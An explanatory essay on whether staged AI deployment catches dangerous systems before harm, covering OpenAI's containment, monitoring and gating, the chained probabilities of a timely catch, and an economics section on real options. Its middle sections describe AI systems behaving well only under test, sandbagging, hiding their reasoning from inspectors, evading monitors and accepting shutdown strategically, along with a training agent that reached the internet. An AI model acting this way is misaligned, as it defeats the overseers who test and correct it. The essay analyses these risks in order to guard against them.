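# Does Staged Deployment Catch Dangerous AI in Time?

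## What staged deployment is and what it would need to do

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps, or stages, each with more users, freedom or resources than the last. Developers also call it incremental or iterative deployment. Between stages is a gate, where the developer decides whether to hold the system back, change it or let it move to the next stage. The safety policies of the leading AI companies follow this pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, along with conditions for halting.

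Many people expect staged deployment to catch dangerous AI because a harmful system would reveal itself early, in a test or a small release, when it gets money, computing power, access and authority only as it earns them. This expectation conflates two questions that could easily have different answers: whether staging is worth the trouble, and whether anyone should rely on it.

### The path of a frontier model

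A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually goes through training, closed testing, use by the developer's own staff, access for a limited group of outsiders, and then general release. After that, it often gains wider permissions as an agent, a system that acts for its user through tools such as a browser or a command line. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" broadly to cover making a system available to particular users or using it for particular real tasks. In this sense, every step after training is a stage of deployment, including use inside the company, known as internal deployment, which the public doesn't see.

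OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises OpenAI's account in detail.

During research, the model receives a great deal of computing power and almost no contact with the outside world. OpenAI once set ten thousand agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Ordinary customers don't get a setup that large. The company keeps frontier training off the internet behind three layers: a sandbox that limits what the model may touch, a virtual machine around that, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI continually has teams of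 its strongest models try to break out. A central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI relies on containment at this stage because it cannot yet rely on alignment, making a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm by itself.

Training has also begun to have safety gates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced a temporary slowdown, said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) continues, but conceded that documentation as rigorous as aviation's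 remains an aspiration.

Internal deployment brings the largest single increase in access. Staff use the model for real work, and it can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past work from Codex, its coding assistant, and partly by probing for particular failures such as bypassing security restrictions. OpenAI applies filters against cyberattacks and help with biological weapons at the same settings it uses for the public, and it monitors everything the model produces, especially for data leaving the company.

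External deployment then brings more users and more kinds of task, and some of the new users will want the model to do harm. OpenAI therefore runs further pre-deployment evaluations (tests on a model before a given group receives it), attacks the model with automated tools, and publishes the results. For the most capable models, it also adds tests by outsiders and reviews the alerts from internal use. OpenAI can still limit access at this stage. Vetted security specialists can get stronger abilities through a programme called Daybreak, and life scientists through one called Rosalind. After release, investigators search across accounts for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model.

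The usual last step is to widen an agent's permissions, but OpenAI's scheme has no separate stage for this. Much of the widening happens later and gradually, as customers connect the model to their own files, payment accounts and business systems. Each customer decides what access to allow, usually with far less information than the developer had.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach Critical, for its skill at finding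 and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR, that have since begun to assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

The number of users rises at every step, but the model's access does not. A model used by staff can access the developer's own source code, which the public version never will, and it may run in larger teams than any customer could pay for. A system trying to cause harm might therefore find its best opportunity well before general release. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and which dates from May 2026, applies to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

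### Two senses of concentrated resources

A resource grant is anything that a stage gives a system to use, such as computing power, money, network access, permissions or authority over people. The worry about staging is that a system receives too many of these grants before anyone finds the fault in it.

In one sense, the resources come under the control of an AI system. People may hand them over, as when staff give a model free access to a codebase, or the system may take them. The highest loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's framework describes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. Ordinary delegation is already well advanced. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people kept formal authority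 over whether to scale, pause or deploy. How much control that authority gives them depends on how well they understand the work.

The other sense concerns the few firms that run such systems. Their computing power, revenue and private access to the strongest models can grow even if every model is perfectly obedient. The gates described above don't test for this. They test whether a model is safe to move to the next stage, and the firm that gains from the model decides whether it passes. The two concerns can also conflict. A company that holds a powerful model at the internal stage keeps it from people who would misuse it, but also remains the only one able to use it.

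### Five conditions for a catch in time

For staged deployment to stop a dangerous system before the damage is done, five things have to go right.

1. The danger shows itself at some stage. A latent failure, one already present in the system but hidden until conditions change, may stay out of sight through every test. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. The middle of its three tiers for loss of control already describes a model able to evade detection reliably across a variety of evaluation methods, and an uneventful stage says little about a model like that.

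2. Someone notices. Bad behaviour can sit in a log that nobody reads. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It has since widened the net, at a cost of roughly a fifth of the computing power that the monitored models use. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity up to more thorough ones, and the aim is an alert within 30 minutes.

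3. Someone with authority stops the rollout. For the gravest alerts, OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to establish a false alarm, failing which they should pause the activity. Practice can lag: when a training agent reached the internet in September 2026, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, but the halt came about two and a half hours later, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Stopping a release is harder than stopping a job, because it costs revenue and reputation and the decision sits with people who answer for both. It does happen. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that same month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

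4. People can survive and reverse the harm done by then. Rollback, meaning withdrawal or a return to an earlier version, works well for a model that runs only on its developer's machines. It does nothing about stolen data, or about a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone may already have downloaded. A 35-second stop prevents the next action and leaves the earlier ones standing.

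5. The next stage is enough like the last for the evidence to carry over. A safety case, the form of argument that engineers use for aircraft and reactors, holds that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", in the definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, adopt. A new context needs a new argument. This bites hard for general-purpose models, whose abilities depend on prompting, on the tools attached and on the other systems around them, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. Employees who use a model honestly for a month are a poor sample of the people who will use it later.

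Developers can do something about each of these. Tests that replay real working sessions resemble the next stage more closely than artificial puzzles do, and OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. That record leaves out whatever the company fails to foresee, and someone still has to check whether any of the recorded conditions have arisen.

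### The chain in numbers

Suppose each condition holds nine times in ten when a dangerous system comes along. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

So if each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, the process catches about 59% of dangerous systems in time and misses 41%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any company. The first condition is met if the danger appears at any stage, so the calculation already allows for second chances at later stages. To catch 99% of dangerous systems, each condition would have to hold about 99.8% of the time. Strong performance on most conditions can't make up for weakness on one. If four hold 99% of the time and the fifth holds 50%, the process catches 48% of dangerous systems in time.

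The links are not fully independent, so even if each works nine times in ten, the share of dangerous systems caught in time could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If no two links ever fail in the same case, each of the five fails in a different tenth of cases, and the process catches only 50%. If all five always fail together, they fail in the same tenth, and the process catches 90%.

Failures will probably cluster. A company in a hurry will test less, read fewer logs and be slower to halt. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them makes several links fail at once, because the danger stays hidden, the monitors have nothing to find and the good behaviour does not carry over to the next stage. Clustering raises the average chance of catching a dangerous system, but the systems that get through are those on which every link failed, and they may be the most dangerous.

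The chance of seeing a danger is also tied to the harm it could do, because both grow with the size of the release. A wider release gives a fault more chances to surface, but it also exposes more people and resources to it. A developer who starts with a small release limits the possible harm but learns less.

### Useful and reliable

A safeguard is useful if people are better off with it, even after accounting for its drawbacks. It is reliable if they can sensibly act as if it will work. A smoke alarm that sounds in six out of ten fires is useful, but it isn't reliable enough to justify leaving the stove on.

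Staged deployment that stopped 59% of dangerous systems would easily pass the usefulness test, and its gates would also find ordinary defects unrelated to catastrophe. Whether 59% is reliable enough depends on how much harm the other 41% could do, because safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A company can miss four bad systems in ten if the worst outcome is a month of wrong invoices, since it can apologise and pay refunds, but if the worst outcome is permanent, it would have no later stage in which to apply what it learned.

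How often dangerous systems arise matters too. If one new model in a hundred were dangerous, again purely for illustration, a 41% miss rate would let one through in roughly every 244 releases. That might be a fair record for a consumer product, but it would be a very bad one when a failure could kill thousands of people. OpenAI already classes a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

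A developer can also rely less on detecting danger by defaulting to caution when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that the model had crossed it. Under a rule like that, the developer holds a system back unless someone can show that it is safe enough, so a missed warning does less damage. The rule also delays many harmless systems, and a company has to be willing to accept that.

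## The argument for testing step by step, and the replies to it

The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the case for staging plainly. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he treats AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop incrementally, test before they use it and keep adjusting for safety. He argues that the usual disaster stories refute themselves because they need people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker adds that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accident figures and changed the rules and designs. The record is impressive,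 but it covers only accidents that left many people alive to learn from them.

OpenAI came to favor staged deployment after changing its view of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. In 2019, when it held back the early language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, it thought of AGI as a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, a developer can only rehearse for the moment, and will treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to deserve. OpenAI's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) instead describes a series of systems, each more useful than the last. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes it at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. In this "continuous world", OpenAI reasons, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one,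 so releasing the current system helps safety and gives society time to adapt.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations that predict crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly still use simple statistical models. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because each improvement depended on data from driving, and safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Because Narayanan and Kapoor locate most of the risk in deployment and rely on slow adoption to limit it, a sudden jump in the underlying methods would not defeat their argument.

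Their own examples, though, show how testing can fail. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to have. In this account, people are protected mostly because hospitals and courts are slow to trust new tools. That is somewhat reassuring about general release, but much less so about internal deployment, where the developer is also the customer.

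Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems gain ability and power in small steps.
2. If a kind of system is dangerous, some example of it will misbehave visibly while it is still too weak or too confined to do irreparable harm.
3. What developers learn from one system holds for the next.
4. Developers and users wait long enough at each step to learn, and act on what they find.

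Therefore, testing and releasing AI step by step will expose dangerous systems before anyone has entrusted them with enough to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI argues for taking small steps and carrying lessons over, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue for waiting. Nobody argues at much length that misbehaviour will appear early and be visible. Pinker observes that no program had yet made a move to take over the lab, but he was writing about the programs of 2018, which he called idiot savants.

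### Good behaviour in the box

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had disputed the assumption that a dangerous AI will misbehave early in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose developers keep a very capable AI in a sandbox, watch it, and let it out only if it is friendly and cooperative. Bostrom's objection, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021), is that "behaving nicely while in the box is a convergent instrumental goal", meaning a step that helps with almost any final aim. An unfriendly AI therefore behaves as well as a friendly one, because good behaviour gets it out. It shows its real aims only once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

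Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) draws on Bostrom's text to describe options the system has besides behaving well. It can under-report its progress and deliberately fail the harder tests. If it suspects that the programmers are reading its internal workings, it can adjust its thinking to account for that. It can let them shut it down if it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom also tells a story, starting with work on driverless cars, to show that a careful project with plenty of advance testing could still end in a treacherous turn.

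This argument assumes a system that has aims reaching beyond the test, understands that its testers will decide its future, and is good enough at deception to keep fooling them. Pinker denies that we should expect such aims: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom agrees with that distinction, since he holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want power, whereas Bostrom infers that it need not be kind, and adds that more resources would help it with most of the goals it might have. They disagree over that last step, and early tests can't settle it if Bostrom is right about what those tests would look like.

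A weaker version of the problem arises without any planning. Muehlhauser recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them evolving to copy faster, so after every mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then rose again. He had been using the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying when they received them.

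Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to get round this by performing the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line in the normal environment and deleting, in real time, any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

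These organisms had no aims or foresight, but selection against a test they could detect was enough to make them evade it. So a developer who trains a model until it passes a fixed set of tests should worry a little, even if the model does no planning. Monitoring in the real environment succeeded where the isolated test had failed, which is more encouraging for staging. But Ofria could safely let his organisms evade the test until he noticed, and he could delete any of them at will.

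### Does the reply make all good news worthless?

John Danaher, a lecturer in law who also works on the philosophy of religion, calls the proposal to test an AI before release the "empirical testing" or "safety test" objection to doom. It rests on the ordinary inference that if a system seems safe in many realistic trials, it probably is. Danaher complains that Bostrom rejects this inference on grounds that would always rule it out.

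Danaher compares Bostrom's reply to one made in a debate about God. Some atheists point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer burning in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none, which counts against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about possible goods to go from "seems pointless" to "is pointless". Critics object that, by the same reasoning, if you came across a bleeding child tied to a tree, you would have no confident reason to help, because for all you know the suffering is necessary to some greater good. Danaher thinks Bostrom's reply creates a similar problem, though one limited to machines. If an AI can hide both its aims and its intelligence, we can't rule out that a dangerous one already exists. In 2015, Danaher wondered whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might be one.

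He draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn may be absurd, a version of David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and people should ignore it as they ignore Hume in daily life. The other is that Bostrom may be right, in which case we should shut down AI research altogether and hope that no dangerous system has already gone undetected.

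The comparison with Hume overlooks motive. Unlike the sun, which gains nothing by rising on schedule, a system that wants to be released gains a lot by behaving well. That is a specific reason to distrust good behavior as evidence, but only in systems that could have such a motive.

Nor does Bostrom's reply make all reassuring evidence worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 new systems are dangerous, and that 5 of those 10 would hide it perfectly while the other 5 have faults they make no effort to hide. Suppose also that a round of testing exposes each unhidden fault 80 per cent of the time and never condemns a safe system. After one clean round, the chance that a system is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to

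(5 + 1) / (5 + 1 + 90) = 6.25 per cent.

More rounds of the same kind push it towards 5/95, or about 5.3 per cent, but never below that. The tests were worth running because they removed nearly all the careless systems. Nearly all the dangerous systems that remain are deceivers. Danaher is right about these, and their number depends on how common skilled deceivers were to begin with, which the tests can't show.

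Other evidence might reveal deception. Bostrom allows that there could be a short period between a system working out that it should deceive people and hiding that fact, though he thinks a capable system might hide it quickly. The defender of staging can answer that developers will build many systems on the way to a capable one, and that systems that deceive clumsily should appear before ones that deceive well. This is a good answer if the steps between systems are small, but it fails if a system can go from not thinking of deception to being good at it between two inspections, or if developers train away the clumsy deception and leave the skilled kind.

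### The setting that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, have an argument that applies even to a system that isn't pretending. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into Before, when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can run any number of experiments Before, but the system has to behave well After, when a failed experiment would kill everyone who could learn from it.

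Their analogy is a co-worker called Bob whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could test him first by making him mock dictator of your town. But during the trial the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so choosing whether to abuse mock power is very different from choosing whether to order the army to "oversee" the next election. Bob might also sincerely mean well throughout the trial and change once he has an army.

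An obvious response is to make a weaker AI believe that it could seize control and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI dumb enough to be fooled is a different AI from the one that matters, and that being told you have a weapon is different from having built one and understood it in detail. Researchers could also try to predict how an AI would act from its internal states, but that requires a theory of how its mind works, and the first real test of that theory would come After, when an AI could actually seize control.

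They also use Newtonian mechanics to show how little a long record of success can prove. Its predictions were superb in a thousand areas, and the only signs that it would fail at very high speeds were tiny, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. In their example, aliens offer great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy the Earth if it goes wrong. A regulator would have needed to refuse permission because of Mercury, even though nearly all the evidence supported the theory.

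The argument depends on there being a first time at which failure is irreversible, and on people knowing too little at present to get past it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed without being able to test in the conditions that count, as with space probes, but they credit this to the builders' strong theories, which they think AI lacks. Pinker's accident statistics don't answer the argument, because everything he cites happened before failure could be irreversible. The more promising objection is that AI may gain power so gradually that no single system ever faces a choice between full obedience and total victory, and that a system that misjudged its chances would fail in a survivable way.

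Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raises a similar worry in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), where he asks why AI can't be tested like cars. He describes how car makers crash test vehicles and then drive them where there is little traffic. These trials predict real crashes fairly well, and if they miss a fault, the worst outcome is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why a reassuring test of an AI could be misleading.

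- The Lance Armstrong problem is that training against deception may produce a model that deceives less, or one that deceives better. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean because he ran an unusually sophisticated doping operation.
- The King Lear problem is that people can observe an AI only while they have power over it. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them the kingdom.
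- The lab mice problem is that today's systems may lack the abilities that researchers most need to study.
- The first contact problem is that systems far beyond human ability might fail in ways nobody can prepare for.

The King Lear problem is a smaller-scale version of the before-and-after argument. Karnofsky compares it to Volkswagen, whose cars ran their emissions controls fully only in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing the cars on real roads and examining the software. The equivalent of a road test for an AI would be giving it a real chance to disempower people, which nobody should do.

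He thinks the problems differ in difficulty, and suggests what might help with some of them. Researchers could learn to read what is going on inside a model, or supervise it with stronger AI systems and surprise audits. They could also train small models to deceive, so they can study deception while it is harmless. He expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, and researchers can now measure how often models recognise a test. He still worried about speed, because by the time the right systems exist to study, companies may already be copying them in large numbers.

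A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gave a more hopeful view of the near term. It argued that better audits of models' internals, adversarial tests of their behaviour and early monitoring after release could "almost entirely mitigate the risk" of unknowingly putting misaligned agents where they could do severe harm. But the claim applies to agents of roughly human-expert ability and does not resolve the first contact problem. It also assumes that developers would greatly improve these tools and use them far more widely.

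### Small steps and sudden jumps

Much of this depends on the size of the steps, which two people have debated. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and several of them deny that danger arrives gradually. He argues that some problems will not appear at safe levels of ability. For example, a system will seriously consider defeating its programmers only once it expects to succeed. Another such problem may be that a system learns to look better behaved than it is. If that happens about midway through the order in which problems appear, half the others will first appear after it, when good behavior is no longer good evidence of safety. He also expects that fast gains in ability will break many safety measures at once.

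A commenter on the list replied that it is much safer to deploy AI iteratively, raising the stakes, time horizons and autonomy a little each time. Each new system then has to behave well in conditions only slightly different from those the last one handled, and developers can use each agent to supervise the next before giving the new one any power.

A second commenter gave what he took to be Yudkowsky's answer, that some abilities improve gradually and others in jumps. A neural network trained to multiply ever longer numbers might memorise a larger and larger times table for a while, then find a general method and suddenly be able to multiply numbers of almost any length. It's also unclear how a system that knows a small times table could supervise one that knows a bigger table.

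The first commenter granted that abilities can appear abruptly, but held that gradual deployment was still far safer than giving an untried system a high-stakes job. Developers could slowly increase the amount of work an AI does without close supervision. They could also limit how far each new model's behaviour departs from that of a model they know to be safe, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. In a given situation it is

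D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the new model's probability of taking action a, q(a) is the old model's, and the sum runs over all the actions.

The second commenter agreed that the gradual course was safer but doubted that it would be available in practice. He thought the KL limit would work against random errors but fail against an opponent looking for a gap, because the danger could be confined to a small part of the model's behaviour. Suppose the new model acts exactly like the old one except in one situation in a million, where it always takes an action that the old model took once in ten thousand times. In that situation the divergence is ln(10,000), or about 9.2, but averaged over all situations it is only about 0.000009. That one situation may be enough for the model to cause harm, and only an absurdly tight limit would exclude it.

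By the end, these two disagreed less than one would expect from the list. Both thought small steps were better than large ones, but they differed over whether developers can choose small steps. A developer controls how much work and access a model gets but can't always control how much its abilities jump.

Mowshowitz takes a similar position on OpenAI's continuity argument. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but he counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that may already have been jumps. A future jump in ability could both make a safety method fail and make that failure more dangerous. He also defends the caution over GPT-2 that OpenAI later disowned. The feared harm never came, but OpenAI learned this while it could still switch the model off, which is the purpose of releasing in stages. In his view, iterative deployment is worthwhile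 only if developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop".

A long history of successful repairs is weaker evidence than it seems that a team will prevent the next problem. In an online discussion, *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a commenter considers a team that notices and fixes one problem, then a second, then a third. This record shows that the team can react, but if anything it makes it less likely that the team will prevent the fourth. A team that has prevented every low-stakes problem gives somewhat better grounds for hope, but staged deployment mostly produces records of problems fixed after they appeared.

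### Could catching small failures make the large one worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reverse the usual objection and ask whether safety measures might do harm by working. In their example, a rock climber is four feet up a cliff that you are certain she can't finish, and she asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. A higher fall is worse, so you shouldn't give it to her.

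For AI, the argument has four premises. A serious failure will occur, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures raise the power we should expect it to have by then. And nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. A gate at which developers find a fault, repair it and send the system onward seems to be this kind of safety measure, because the repair lets AI become more powerful before it seriously fails.

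Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists say that safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection because it requires ever more precision, whereas doing damage requires none. AI might help improve the safeguards, but if its power to protect and its power to harm grow together, one bad fluctuation is enough to cause disaster, and the later it comes, the worse it will be.

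Mitigators accept that AI failures will happen and want to limit the damage, as nets and cushions soften a climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, but they think it faces the same limits at the largest scale, where some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. They also think mitigation can make the eventual failure worse by delaying it, like chalk that lets a climber get higher before she falls. They allow that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, could both help the climber up and slow her fall, and that these might be worth having.

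Holists object to looking only at the first failure. They argue that if a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though that makes the first attack a bigger one. Some holists add that the benefits of AI may outweigh the disaster, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a dangerous gamble. Others say that a serious failure teaches more than a mild one, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their own reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. That seems too quick, because learning from one fall changes later climbs. But the holists' point about learning is also awkward for staged deployment, which assumes that mild failures teach enough.

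The argument depends most on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safeguard a failure is certain and does damage D, and that with the safeguard it happens with probability q but does ten times the damage. The safeguard is worth having if q × 10D is less than D, which means the chance of failure must fall below one in ten. Cappelen and colleagues assume that q is 1, in which case no safeguard that makes failures more damaging is worth having.

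The argument also assumes that developers will keep building stronger models, but a deployment gate can lead them to turn back. The argument has real force if a developer treats every warning as a fault to repair on the way to a stronger model, because each repair makes further progress possible. It has much less force if the developer will sometimes abandon a line of models because of what a small failure revealed.

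## What economics says a staged rollout is worth

Economists can estimate the value of a gate at which a developer can still turn back. They call the chance to invest now or later a real option, by analogy with the financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more information. Anyone who makes an irreversible choice today gives up that value, which is a cost on top of the money spent.

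### The price of deciding now

The economist Robert Pindyck explains the idea with a factory in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). The factory costs $800, has no resale value and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected output is worth $1,100, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. The usual business-school rule is to build whenever the expected profit is positive.

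But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen can expect a profit of $386 in today's money. It gives up the first widget, worth $100, but avoids a 50% chance of spending $800 on a factory whose later output is worth only $500, which saves $150 on average. Paying later saves about another $36 on average. The net gain of $86 is the option value.

The firm would do better to build at once than to wait if the factory cost less than $642 or if the price had more than an 88 per cent chance of rising.

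Environmental economists had already made the same point about harm to nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) considered the choice to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will later value it wild. Developers can postpone building but can't restore the wilderness afterwards. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that planners who ignore the fact that they may learn more will always understate the case for preservation. They define option value as what later information is worth if you preserve the land, minus what that information is worth if you don't.

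Fisher and Hanemann then apply the idea to pollution, where the irreversible step is failing to act. If sewage keeps flowing into a lake, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may never return even after the sewage stops. A developer who keeps running an AI system whose safety is in doubt while waiting for better evidence could be in the polluter's position, because delay preserves options only if harm isn't building up in the meantime.

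*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

### How long to wait

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked how far the benefits of a project should exceed its cost before anyone goes ahead. One of their examples was a canal through the Everglades, which would permanently damage the wetland. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later set out the general theory in a 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. The standard rule is to invest once the value of the project reaches

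V* = I × β / (β − 1).

Here I is the cost, which the investor can't recover, and V is the present value of the finished project, which changes at random. V* is the value of V at which the investor should stop waiting. β is a number above 1 that measures the penalty for waiting for a higher V. If the investor raises the target V* by 1 per cent, the present value of a dollar received on reaching it falls by about β per cent, because V will take longer to reach the target and may never do so.

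Suppose V and I are both 1 today and β is 2. An investor who waits for V to reach some target T will gain T − 1, and discounting for the wait multiplies that gain by 1/T². A target of 1.5 is worth 0.22 today, a target of 2 is worth 0.25, and a target of 3 is worth 0.22. The best target is 2, which matches the formula. Building the project today would earn nothing, but the right to build it later is worth a quarter of the project's cost.

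β itself comes from

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² ).

The interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of its value, which the investor forgoes by waiting. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. If r and δ are both 4 per cent, as in Pindyck's baseline, the formula shrinks to

β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²).

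At 20 per cent volatility, β is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40 per cent, β is about 1.37, and the multiple rises to about 3.7. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the project value worth waiting for. A higher payout lowers it, so if δ doubles to 8 per cent while volatility stays at 20 per cent, the multiple falls to about 1.4. For an AI company, the payout is the revenue it loses while a finished model awaits release.

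*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) points out that the rule has the same form as a firm's markup of price over cost. An investor who raises the target makes a larger gain but makes it later, just as a firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales.

The values 2 and 3.7 are not safety margins for AI. The investor in this model learns just by watching V and can never lose more than I. A company that releases a dangerous system can do damage far greater than what it spent, and most of that damage may fall on other people. The formula still shows that investors should demand a wide margin even when they risk only their own money and are indifferent to risk. It also assumes that they can wait, but competition from rivals can make waiting impossible, as Pindyck notes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared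 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explores this problem in the race to build AGI.

### Paying to learn

A developer spends money and effort on each stage of deployment to learn something, so a stage is more than a wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install AI throughout its business now, run a pilot, or wait. Next year the company will see how good AI has become and can then decide whether to install it. The pilot earns nothing by itself, but it makes the company better at using whatever AI arrives later.

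If next year's AI will be worth either 1 or 3 to a company, with equal odds, and will cost 2 to install, then waiting is worth 0.5, ignoring interest, because the company will install the AI only in the good case, for a gain of 1. A pilot that makes the company 20 per cent better at using AI raises the AI's value in the good case from 3 to 3.6, and the expected gain from 0.5 to 0.8. The pilot is therefore worth running if it costs less than 0.3. In Tewari's general result, too, a pilot beats waiting only when the expected value of what the company learns from it exceeds its cost, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot.

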